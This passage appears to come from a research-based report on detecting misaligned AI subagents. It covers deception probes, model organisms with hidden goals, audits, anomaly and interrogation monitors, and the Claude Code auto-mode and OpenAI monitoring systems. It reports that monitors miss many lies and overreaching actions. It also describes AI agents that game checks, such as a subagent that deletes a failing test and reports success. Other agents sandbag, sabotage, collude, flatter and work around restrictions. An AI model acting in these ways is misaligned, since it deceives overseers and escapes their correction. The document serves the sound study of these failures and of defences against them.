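A behavioural test can miss an objective that a component does not reveal during testing. If the company runs the new model on its own machines, it can also record the activations behind each reply and check them, usually with a probe, for signs that the model is, for example, stating something it represents as false. Running a probe takes far less compute than having a second language model read all the traffic, so the company could use one both to screen the model before admission and to monitor it afterwards.

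### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer the token has a new list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Call one such list h. To build a linear probe, researchers collect h from two contrasting sets of examples, such as honest and deceptive replies, and look for a direction w along which the two sets lie far apart. A new example then gets the score

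w · h + b.

w · h means multiplying each number in w by the matching number in h and adding up the products. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount. One way to find w is to subtract the average h for honest examples from the average h for deceptive ones. Another is logistic regression, which finds the w and b that best predict the labels.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the researchers had six labelled replies:

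| Reply | h | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 3) | −8 |
| Honest | (2, 2) | −4 |
| Honest | (3, 4) | −3 |
| Deceptive | (4, 2) | 2 |
| Deceptive | (5, 1) | 6 |
| Deceptive | (6, 3) | 7 |

The honest replies average (2, 3) and the deceptive ones average (5, 2), so w = (3, −1). With b = −8, the point halfway between the two averages scores zero. The first deceptive reply scores 3 × 4 − 1 × 2 − 8 = 2.

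A threshold of zero separates these six replies perfectly, but it may raise too many alarms in real use. The company should instead score a large sample of harmless outputs from its own system and set the threshold above, say, 99% of them. If that threshold is 4, the deceptive reply at (4, 2) gets through, while an honest report about invoice fraud that lands at (5, 2) scores 5 and raises a false alarm. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) points out that real probes can also fire on honest text that merely talks about deception.

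### Probes trained on instructed deception

Probes first drew attention as a screen for misaligned models in 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to sleeper agents, the models with a planted trigger described earlier. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), which extends probes to groups of agents, reports that these simple "defection probes" reliably detected the sleeper agents. But researchers had built those models to defect on a known cue, and a goal that emerged during ordinary training might look different inside the model.

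In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe to detect strategic deception. Their training examples paired system prompts that called for honesty or deception with short factual statements. They cut off the last five words of each statement and trained the probe on the five tokens before the cut. To score a reply, they averaged the probe's scores for all its tokens. They set the threshold using ordinary replies to everyday requests, allowing the probe to flag 1% of them.

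The probe's published recall of at least 96% on a role-playing dataset depended on an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and could reproduce the 96% only by copying this apparent mistake. When they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%.

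With the endings of the training statements removed, the two classes differ mainly in their system prompts, so the probe may learn to detect the instruction to deceive. Mohsin and Rahman cite a 2026 study by Kumar, which found that deception probes respond to a deceptive prompt whether or not the model goes on to deceive. They also cite Boxo and colleagues, who found that AUROC fell by 10 to 30 points when they removed the words that gave the behaviour away. Such a probe might still help against planted instructions, but it may have nothing to detect if the model's goal came from training.

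Training on deception that nobody requested would be the obvious remedy, but labelled examples are rare, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued in 2025. One way to get some is to give a model the same prompt many times without telling it whether to deceive. Luikham did this with single models, and a later section covers groups of models.

### Models trained to hide a goal

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, called a "model organism", to have a hidden goal and then test whether a probe detects the lie when the model denies having that goal. But it is hard to know whether the model is lying. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a probe that doesn't flag the sentence has made no error.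 Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

The researchers therefore trained 13 new model organisms of seven kinds. For each kind, they wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, had a base model answer about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had a second model make small corrections to the answers. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the answers, including the written reasoning. One organism treats the user as a woman without saying so. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine "allée", but when asked directly, it answers that it doesn't know the user's gender. The researchers kept only those denials where the model's reasoning showed the hidden assumption.

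Three detectors that work without reading the reasoning did much worse on these organisms than on the same base models when a prompt told them to lie. One was the Goldowsky-Dill probe. The "did-you-lie" probe, a new design, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and examines the activations at its yes or no. The third detector uses no activations. It asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect reply and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans toward yes or no. The figures are medians:

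| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest replies that the detector lets through, so a detector that never flags anything gets 0.5. The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, but one is almost useless at its threshold. Part of the sharp drop in performance therefore comes from a threshold that no longer suits the data, which an operator could adjust. But with an AUROC of 0.75, even the best threshold would miss many lies, flag many honest replies, or both.

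The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the system prompt about the user's gender instead of fine-tuning it, the Goldowsky-Dill probe again performed at chance, so it fails on this style of concealment with or without fine-tuning. The did-you-lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy.

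Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported a more optimistic result in *Telling FIBS*. They used seven of these organisms and an eighth that steers customers toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. They asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal. A denial was a lie if the organism had that goal and honest if the goal belonged to another organism, so the wording alone could not reveal which denials were lies.

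Their scoring method adds a question to the transcript, "Did you respond truthfully?", and fills in the answer for the model. The probe scores the activations once with "Yes" and once with "No", and the final score is the difference. Anything in the conversation that pushes both scores up or down equally cancels out. As a baseline, the researchers left out the probe and compared how likely the model itself was to answer "No" or "Yes". The thresholds in this table allow at most 2% false alarms:

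| Organism's hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Probe recall | Baseline recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
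| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Fails maths questions on purpose in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

The median AUROC is 0.91, but the median recall is only 40%. A higher AUROC does not always mean higher recall. The probe has a higher AUROC on the self-promoting organism than on the one that assumes a female user, yet it catches about a third as many of the self-promoting organism's lies. The baseline, which uses the model's own leaning toward a confession, has a median recall of 39%, so a trained probe adds little on average on these organisms. However, the probe and the baseline differ considerably on individual organisms and might catch more lies together.

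A probe's results also depend heavily on the context in which it is run, as the Bird Labs organism shows. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model to promote the provider only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. It behaves normally for free-tier customers, and the probe flags only 2% of its denials to them. This low rate may well be correct, because the model has no goal to hide in that context. But an auditor who tested only the free tier would conclude that the component was aligned.

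The result for the maths organism supports the same conclusion. The AUROC for its denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when a maths question and the organism's deliberately wrong answer came before them in the transcript. The AUROC also rose for the other seven organisms. A tester should therefore give the component a task in the area of concern before asking about its goals, which requires some idea of what that area is.

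Both groups needed proof of what the model believed, so they tested only lies that showed up in its written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues describe this as circular, because to prove that a model is lying, researchers must already have a method that detects the lie. The tests therefore leave out lies that nobody can detect. Cooney and colleagues also did not train any model organism to evade the detectors.

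A model may also pursue a harmful goal without lying. Mohsin and Rahman mention work by Haralambiev in which a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade the probes. A testing subagent that sincerely considers deleting a failing test good practice would presumably evade them too.

### How far better training examples help

Cooney and colleagues tried to improve the Goldowsky-Dill probe by replacing its training examples with more varied ones designed by Natarajan and colleagues. Across 31 models, the probe's median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The effect varied widely between models, even closely related ones. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

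Hollinsworth and colleagues used a far larger collection, FIBS, which has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood that the context exposes, such as a claim that contradicts an earlier tool result. About three quarters are existing conversations with an added question like "Did you answer accurately?". The original reply and the answer to this question can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. An honest admission after a lie counts as honest, and a false confession after an honest reply counts as deceptive. A probe trained on all four combinations cannot succeed just by detecting that something earlier in the conversation was wrong, as it could with simpler training pairs.

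With this data, probes kept improving on SHADE-Arena as the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts. SHADE-Arena is a benchmark in which the system prompt instructs an agent to complete a hidden side task while it does the user's work. The number of sources mattered less than the number of transcripts. Changing the number of sources moved the average AUROC by at most 0.015 when the total was held at 15,000 transcripts, and by at most 0.005 at 39,000.

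The probe's design also matters. The study's most elaborate probe, called "axial," is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and from every token of the final exchange. On the seven organisms the two studies share, it reached a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe. Both figures come from somewhat easier conditions than those in the table above. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute between 0.09 and 0.21 of the gap to design, depending on which layer the simple probe uses. Design could therefore account for anything from about half the gap to all of it.

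On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The lead was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, which matters more in practice. At that rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the sabotage onward. The researchers set this threshold on the test data, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results. For BashArena, a second benchmark with longer tasks, they had to make the added question more specific to limit false alarms, so they asked about actions "towards a hidden side task". That wording fits the attack they had planted, but a company would have to choose its question without knowing the attack.

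Kumar's objection also applies here, because the agents had instructions to sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly address it by counting the steps before the sabotage begins as harmless, even though the agent already has the instruction. But they pool those steps with steps from honest runs, as Mohsin and Rahman observe, so the published AUROC does not measure how well the probe separates an agent that has begun to sabotage from one that has only received the instruction.

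The best evidence on falsehoods that researchers did not induce comes from models developed in China, which often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked such models 90 of these questions. For models with at least 9 billion parameters, every probe they tried separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. On the largest model, Kimi K3, the axial probe flagged every false answer and no truthful one, at a threshold set in advance on FIBS. A linear probe trained on the same data caught only 17% of the false answers. The test excluded the 81% to 92% of answers that a judge model had placed between plainly truthful and plainly false. It therefore left out half-truths, which a careful misaligned component is probably more likely to produce than plain falsehoods.

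Probes are much less dependable on small models. On the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, a similar preset threshold flagged most honest answers along with the false ones. A company that uses small, cheap models for its subagents should not rely on probe results from large ones.

### Audits for hidden objectives

An alignment audit checks whether a model has an objective that its operator does not know about, which is a wider question than whether one reply is a lie. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a game to test this kind of audit. One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's replies during training, and to refuse to admit it. Other teams then tried to find the objective. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. Cooney and colleagues count this among the strongest evidence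 in the field that a model deliberately trained to have a goal had actually adopted it.

Its successor AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours, each trained into several models that resist confessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite it as a case in which methods that use a model's internals did not improve an AI auditing agent's results. AuditBench's main base model, Llama 3.3 70B, may be part of the reason. Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified model about four of the behaviours, none of which it had been trained to show, and it confessed to them 17.5% to 20% of the time. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. An auditor who relies on a Llama model's self-reports will therefore get many false confessions, and a probe trained on those reports will learn from wrong labels.

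Auditors usually do not know which behaviour to look for, so they have no labelled examples to train a probe. A sparse autoencoder can help. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item stands for a recognisable concept. An auditor can then look up which concepts are active when the model behaves oddly. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that when labels exist, dictionary items do not consistently beat simple linear probes. That comparison does not measure how useful the items are for a search without labels.

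An activation oracle is a newer tool for the same purpose. Researchers train an adapter so that a language model can answer plain-English questions about activations inserted into it, without seeing the text they came from. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked one "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" about their eight organisms. Its median AUROC was 0.94 and its median recall 43% at the 2% threshold, barely above the axial probe. It caught 92% and 88% of the lies told by the two organisms that conceal the user's gender, but only 13% of those told by the one that flatters Anthropic researchers. Oracles take far more compute to run than probes. They are also close copies of the model under examination, and the researchers caution that this may leave them open to collusion with it.

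Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that a lie detector could add useful evidence to an audit, which is their weak hope. Their strong hope is that a detector could support claims such as "with at least 95% probability, this model does not believe it has goal G", and they judge this to be far out of reach. The later results with larger probes improve the ranking of lies, but a screen that misses more than half the lies of a typical organism still cannot clear a component.

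### Adapters and fine-tuned checkpoints

Fine-tuning changes how a model represents things, so a probe built for the original model may not work on the new version. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested this with probes for harmful requests in four model families. In the successor models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by up to 35°, but the old probes ranked requests about as well as before. This is partly because a direction turned by 35° keeps cos 35° ≈ 82% of its length along the old one. In the example with six replies, the 10-point gap between the average scores would shrink to about 8 points, which is still wide.

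Thresholds are more fragile. A threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and on a separate set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

Mohsin and Rahman found the same problem when the goal existed only in an adapter. They trained one adapter on the replies of agents that had colluded in a committee, with the instructions to collude removed, and another on the replies of honest agents. A probe trained only on instructed agents separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At its original threshold, meant to allow 1% false alarms, it flagged every run with the colluding adapter, but also 21% of runs with the honest adapter and 28% of runs with the unmodified model. A second probe, trained on agents' own choices, raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs. The researchers acknowledge that the first probe may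 also have detected traces of the colluders' writing style. Boxo and colleagues had found that general-purpose probes performed near chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57, on a behaviour trained into the weights.

The company can recalibrate a threshold by scoring honest work from the modified model, which requires no examples of misalignment. It can also train a new probe for each adapter, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, by running the labelled transcripts through the model with the adapter attached.

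A weight-based screen would examine the adapter's numbers directly, without running any task, and so would not depend on finding the right trigger. The most common kind of adapter stores two thin matrices, A and B, and changes a weight matrix W of the original model into

W + BA.

If W is 5,000 by 5,000 and the adapter has rank 128, a typical setting for these organisms, A and B together hold 1.28 million numbers, compared with 25 million in W. A screen could summarise BA, for example by its size in each layer and the directions it changes most, and pass the summary to a classifier trained on adapters whose behaviour is already known.

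Labelled examples are even scarcer for this approach than for probes, because a whole adapter counts as one example. Hollinsworth and colleagues could test a probe on 2,442 lies from the eight organisms, but a weight-based screen would have only eight positive cases, all made by similar methods. Knowing that the weights have changed also helps little, since Mohsin and Rahman's honest adapter changed them too. Some of the undetectable backdoors described earlier would also get past such a screen.

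### Components behind an API

All of these methods need the model's activations or weights. A company that uses a model through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends back text, can't access either. Mohsin and Rahman list this as a limit of their own method, which can't be used on systems built on closed models. If the billing system's coding subagent runs on such a model, the company cannot probe it.

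The company can still copy the subagent's transcript into an open model and probe that model as it processes the text. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents under pressure, does this with transcripts from Google's Gemini, using GLM-4.7-Flash as the open model. The probe for falsified results reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The false-positive rate is per turn, so if errors were independent, a harmless run of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% setting. The probe measures how GLM represents Gemini's text, so it works as an inexpensive text monitor and misses anything Gemini represented but did not write.

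The provider of a closed model can run probes itself, and some providers have built them for production. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers++, a 2026 defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It combines activations from several layers and scores the text while the model is still generating it. But jailbreaks come from users, and a provider that watches for them may not watch for a subagent that works against the user's company. The company would need the provider to run a suitable probe for this and share the scores.

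## Reading messages and reasoning before they are passed on

A company that uses a closed model cannot probe its activations, but it can give the model's output to another language model and ask whether the subagent has overstepped its task. Such a monitor can be used wherever text passes from one component to another. However, the subagent wrote much of the evidence the monitor reads, and may have left things out or described them favourably.

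### One result on its way to the coordinator

Take the testing subagent that deletes a failing test and reports success. Before the coordinator receives the reply, the system gives a monitor the following record (an invented one):

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Write and run tests for the new invoice format |
| Tool calls | Ran 40 tests, of which one failed; deleted the file with the failing test; ran the other 39, which passed |
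| Written reasoning | "The rounding test keeps failing and I can't see why. Without it the run is clean." |
| Message | "All tests pass. The new format is ready." |

The monitor's instructions end with a question, such as "Did the subagent do anything its task did not authorise, or report anything its actions do not support?", and a request for a score from 0 to 10. Suppose the gate holds every reply that scores 6 or more. If the monitor returns a 9, the gate keeps the reply from the coordinator while a person looks at the deleted test. If the monitor had returned a 2, the reply would have gone through, and the reviewing subagent would have started from a false report.

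The monitor's score depends on which parts of the record it receives. The message alone gives no reason for suspicion. The tool calls reveal the deletion, but subagents sometimes have good reason to delete a test. In this case, the reasoning settles whether the deletion was justified. But if the subagent had written "this test covers the old format", the deletion would have looked innocent even if that was false. More text can therefore make a monitor better or worse, and the two developers discussed below made opposite choices about whether to provide it.

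The wording of the question matters too. In the test of skill scanners described earlier, a language model did much better when researchers asked it about loosened oversight than when they asked about malice. The testing subagent shows no malice either, so a monitor that looks only for hostile intent could easily let its report through.

### Uncertainty as a warning sign

Some monitors do not interpret the text at all. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, measured how unsure an agent was at the moment it chose an action. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When an agent is about to name a suspect in a detective game, for example, those probabilities show how torn it is between the suspects. The usual measure is entropy,

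H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the options. An agent that is certain has an entropy of 0. One that is split evenly between two suspects has an entropy of 1, and one split evenly among ten has about 3.3.

Barbi and colleagues added two further statistics. Varentropy measures how much the "surprise" of each option, −log₂ p, varies around the entropy. An even split between two suspects has a varentropy of 0 because both are equally surprising, while a 90–10 split has lower entropy (0.47) but higher varentropy (0.90). Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a distribution. For each turn, the researchers took the highest value of each statistic over the tokens that mattered. They trained a small classifier on these values and the turn number, using finished games, to predict whether the group would succeed. If the predicted chance of success fell below a threshold,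 the system reset the conversation before the agent could act.

In one version of the detective game, one agent knows what the culprit looks like and the other knows what the suspects look like. The first agent asks questions and eventually makes an accusation, which ends the game. These are the results for agents built on Qwen-2.5-72B:

| Intervention | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 23.9 |
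| One reset allowed | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Two resets allowed | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Resets triggered by the worst classifier | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Reset of the flagged agent's step only | 56.6% | 20.1 |

Some of the gain could have come from giving the agents a second try, but the timing of the reset clearly matters. The worst classifier used nearly as many turns as the best one with a single reset but gained only about two points. Resetting only the flagged agent's step did not help, presumably because the misleading conversation was still there when the agent tried again.

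Across three models and two versions of the game, the main gains ranged from 4.1 to 10.6 percentage points. The largest reported gain, 17.4 points, came from Llama-3.1-70B with 14 suspects and two resets. The published version of the paper by Barbi and colleagues reports a gain of at most 2.5% on code generation, which is the more relevant task for a company that writes billing software.

The researchers also used GovSim, an existing simulation in which agents fish from a shared lake. After each round the remaining fish double in number, up to the original stock. If the lake starts with 100 fish, the group can take 50 per round indefinitely. If it takes 60 per round, the stock falls to 80 after the first round and 40 after the second, and the agents empty the lake in the third. The agents talk after each harvest, and the monitor could send them back to repeat the last discussion, with no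 memory of the reset, but it could not return any fish to the lake.

With agents built on Qwen-1.5-110B, the lake survived all 12 rounds in 11 of 20 games (55%), up from 7 of 20 (35%). The 95% intervals extend about 20 points either way, so the difference could be chance. With GPT-4o agents, the lake already survived in every game, and the harvest rose from 69.1% to 76.0% of the sustainable maximum.

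The "rogue" agents in these experiments were confused rather than misaligned. Barbi and colleagues examined 50 alarms by hand and found that 48% involved false information shared by an agent, 16% involved an agent that kept asking about the same suspect, and 12% involved an agent that lost track of its role or forgot what it had learned. They found nothing wrong in the remaining 24%. A subagent pursuing an unauthorised objective may choose its next step with high confidence, and the low entropy would make it look reliable. The method is therefore better suited to the ordinary faults that probably cause most failures than to misalignment. It also needs records of earlier successes and failures to train on, and access to token probabilities, although those of the ten most likely tokens were enough.

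*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader set of signals and needs no examples of failure. It trains a network to compress and reconstruct the logs of normal runs, including each agent's running time, token count, tool use and numerical summaries of what it wrote. The network reconstructs unusual runs poorly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. A language model then names the likely kind of failure or marks the run as harmless, and another traces the problem to the agent that started it. Such a monitor can detect misbehaviour that nobody anticipated, but it will also flag new kinds of legitimate work, and it may accept a subagent that was already misbehaving when the company recorded its "normal" logs.

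### Agents that keep up appearances

Misaligned agents can be confident and still look cooperative. *Who's the Mole?* tests four ways in which an agent might harm its group while staying in its role. The experiments compare three communication structures. In the first, all agents discuss the task as peers and vote. In the second, a coordinator distributes the work and a validator checks the result. In the third, an analyst at the top divides the task, specialists solve the parts, and a validator at the bottom puts them together. The table gives the share of programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark that each group solved, with one malicious agent in every row except the first:

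| Hidden behaviour | Peers | Coordinator | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 72% | 76% |
| Argues for a workable but inferior solution | 74% | 67% | 72% |
| Presents invented facts as common knowledge | 55% | 61% | 66% |
| Shifts the discussion to a different problem | 51% | 56% | 62% |
| Delays the group with needless detail | 77% | 70% | 73% |

The peers started with the highest score and lost the most, since no agent could stop a false claim before it reached the rest of the group. But a layered structure does not always limit the damage. In the paper's results on school mathematics, the layered groups' accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when the malicious agent shifted the problem, while the peers' accuracy fell only from 96% to 89%. The paper nonetheless describes layered groups as robust on this task.

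The delaying agent did little harm to accuracy, but it raised token use by 15% to 83% across the three structures and six sets of tasks. In the billing system, a subagent like this could exhaust the shared computing budget without submitting a wrong answer.

The paper's detector, AgentXposed, uses ideas from personality psychology and police interviewing. A language model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on the six traits of the HEXACO personality model, including honesty-humility, based only on what the agent writes, and updates the scores during the conversation. If an agent's scores change by more than one point on average from their starting values, the system begins questioning it. Each question builds on the agent's previous answers and is meant to expose contradictions between them. The system then decides whether to name the agent as malicious based on the size of the final change in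 scores.

In conversations about multiple-choice questions, the share of agents with hidden malicious behaviours that AgentXposed identified ranged from 56.25%, for agents that caused delays in groups of peers, to 77.5%, for agents that argued for inferior solutions in layered groups. Between 75% and 84% of its flags were correct, but every test conversation contained a malicious agent, so that share would be much lower in a system of mostly honest subagents. AgentXposed did far better on agents that made no attempt to hide, identifying up to 95% of them.

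These results suggest that questioning an agent helps most when its aim affects what it argues for. An agent that is trying to delay can answer every question sensibly, because each of its contributions is reasonable on its own. A token count, which *LumiMAS* includes among its features, would probably catch such an agent better.

The researchers also tested two responses to a flagged agent, but only for the agent that argues for inferior solutions. Removing the agent raised accuracy by about ten points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic but lowered accuracy on programming, possibly because the group then had one fewer agent. Reminding the agent of its role and task raised programming accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

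In all of these experiments, a prompt told the agent to misbehave. An objective trained into the weights may be harder to find by questioning, especially if it stays inactive until a particular cue appears. *The Adaptive Interrogator* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case for agents that a company rents through an API. A "judge" agent questions the group, and an evolutionary algorithm improves the questions over repeated attempts. The goal is to find questions that make an agent with a hidden trigger reveal itself without alarming the others.

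Khan and colleagues tested several types of trigger in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. They report detection of up to 100% in specific configurations, though others may do worse, and negligible false positives on harmless systems. The approach shows why active questioning can add to passive reading, since transcripts of ordinary work contain nothing to detect if the trigger never occurs there.

### The classifier in Claude Code

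Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and paid less attention to them over time. In auto mode, a second model makes this decision. Before an action runs, this classifier checks it against more than twenty rules on matters such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and skipping a review. It also assesses whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

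The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that a persuasive justification cannot influence the verdict. It also removes the results of tool calls, since hostile instructions usually enter that way. In the billing example, the classifier would receive the task and the deletion but not the agent's reasoning or final message. The classifier did worse on real cases of overstepping when Anthropic included the agent's text and the tool results. When it received only tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

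The company published these error rates:

| Test set | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions during employees' work | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | 17% missed |
| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to a subagent that oversteps its task, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. A better description of dangerous commands would therefore not help much, and Anthropic reports finding no change to the instructions whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

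The 0.4% rate of wrong blocks applies to single actions. If errors were independent, a run of 200 such actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic limits the disruption from each wrong block by returning the reason to the agent, which can then try a safer route. These figures also depend on a fast first filter that passes only suspicious actions to a slower check. A later section discusses this arrangement along with thresholds.

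The tests provide less evidence about misaligned models. Anthropic tuned the classifier on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had examples of those, and wrote that it was not then seeing models pursue their own goals in practice. Blocking a dangerous action works whatever the motive, but a model with its own goal might choose different actions from an overeager one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, during each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Only six of the commands that the testers rejected got past the classifier, so requiring approval from both would have raised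 the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in someone else's test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Their attention also faded with repetition, and they rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A company that relies on a person to approve every message between subagents would probably see the same decline, since there are far more of those messages.

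Attackers who study a classifier can find more of its gaps. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic had never seen. Extra information from the environment therefore helped, whereas the agent's own account of events had hurt. Apollo built these attacks to find failures, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

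A monitor's contribution is hard to separate from that of the model it watches. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the models resisted nearly all attacks even without its classifier.

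Auto mode does much worse when requests are ambiguous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 scenarios about administering software systems, which deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Because of that deliberate ambiguity, this rate doesn't represent everyday work either, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own finding that the classifier struggles most with the scope of consent.

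Part of the 81% came from actions that never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows edits inside the project directory without a check because people can review them later through version control. At the billing company, the classifier would check commands and outside connections but not the coding subagent's changes to the repository, so the company would need a separate check for the code.

### Checks when work changes hands

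A classifier that judges actions by the user's wishes can fail when an agent delegates, because the subagent receives the coordinator's instruction in place of the user's message. Suppose the user asks for a report on unpaid invoices, and the coordinator tells a subagent to delete the old ones. A monitor that watches only the subagent would see it following a clear instruction to delete.

Auto mode's classifier checks a delegated instruction before the subagent starts, while the user's original request is still available for comparison, and can refuse the delegation. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier also reviews each message Claude sends to another agent before it is delivered. If a server-side review returns no verdict on an action, the system denies the action.

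Another check runs when the subagent finishes, because it may have read hostile instructions during its work. The classifier reviews the subagent's full history of actions. If it finds a problem, it adds a security warning to the result but still passes it on, and the coordinator decides what to do with it. This keeps useful work available after a false alarm, but the coordinator is a language model that may ignore the warning, and the suspect text is by then in its context. A company with a shared memory might prefer to quarantine a flagged result, since a copy saved without its warning would look like any other note.

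Anthropic's published error rates cover the classifier's verdicts on actions, with no separate figures for delegation and return. Checking a returned result is also harder than checking an action in one respect, because a result can be harmful for what it leaves out. For example, a reviewing subagent might notice a security flaw and not report it, without taking any single action that looks dangerous.

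### Monitoring after the fact at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor receives the agents' entire record, including tool calls and written reasoning. When OpenAI described the system, it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most capable model at the time. Reviewers receive the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

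A delay of minutes is acceptable for finding patterns of misbehaviour, but a subagent's result may pass through several other components in that time. The system therefore detects misbehaviour rather than blocking it. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster version could eventually check actions before they happen.

In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of records and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most about one per 10,000 records. Many of these came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. The monitor raised none at the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI found came from agents that were too eager to complete a task and, for example, worked around a restriction or tried to upload files to the public internet.

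In one case, an automated process sent an agent hundreds of identical messages asking for the time, and the agent eventually replied with instructions to delete the sender's login keys. OpenAI interpreted this as extreme confusion, while some outside readers thought the agent was trying to stop the messages. Whichever interpretation is right, if the recipient had been another agent with permission to run commands, it could have followed the instructions.

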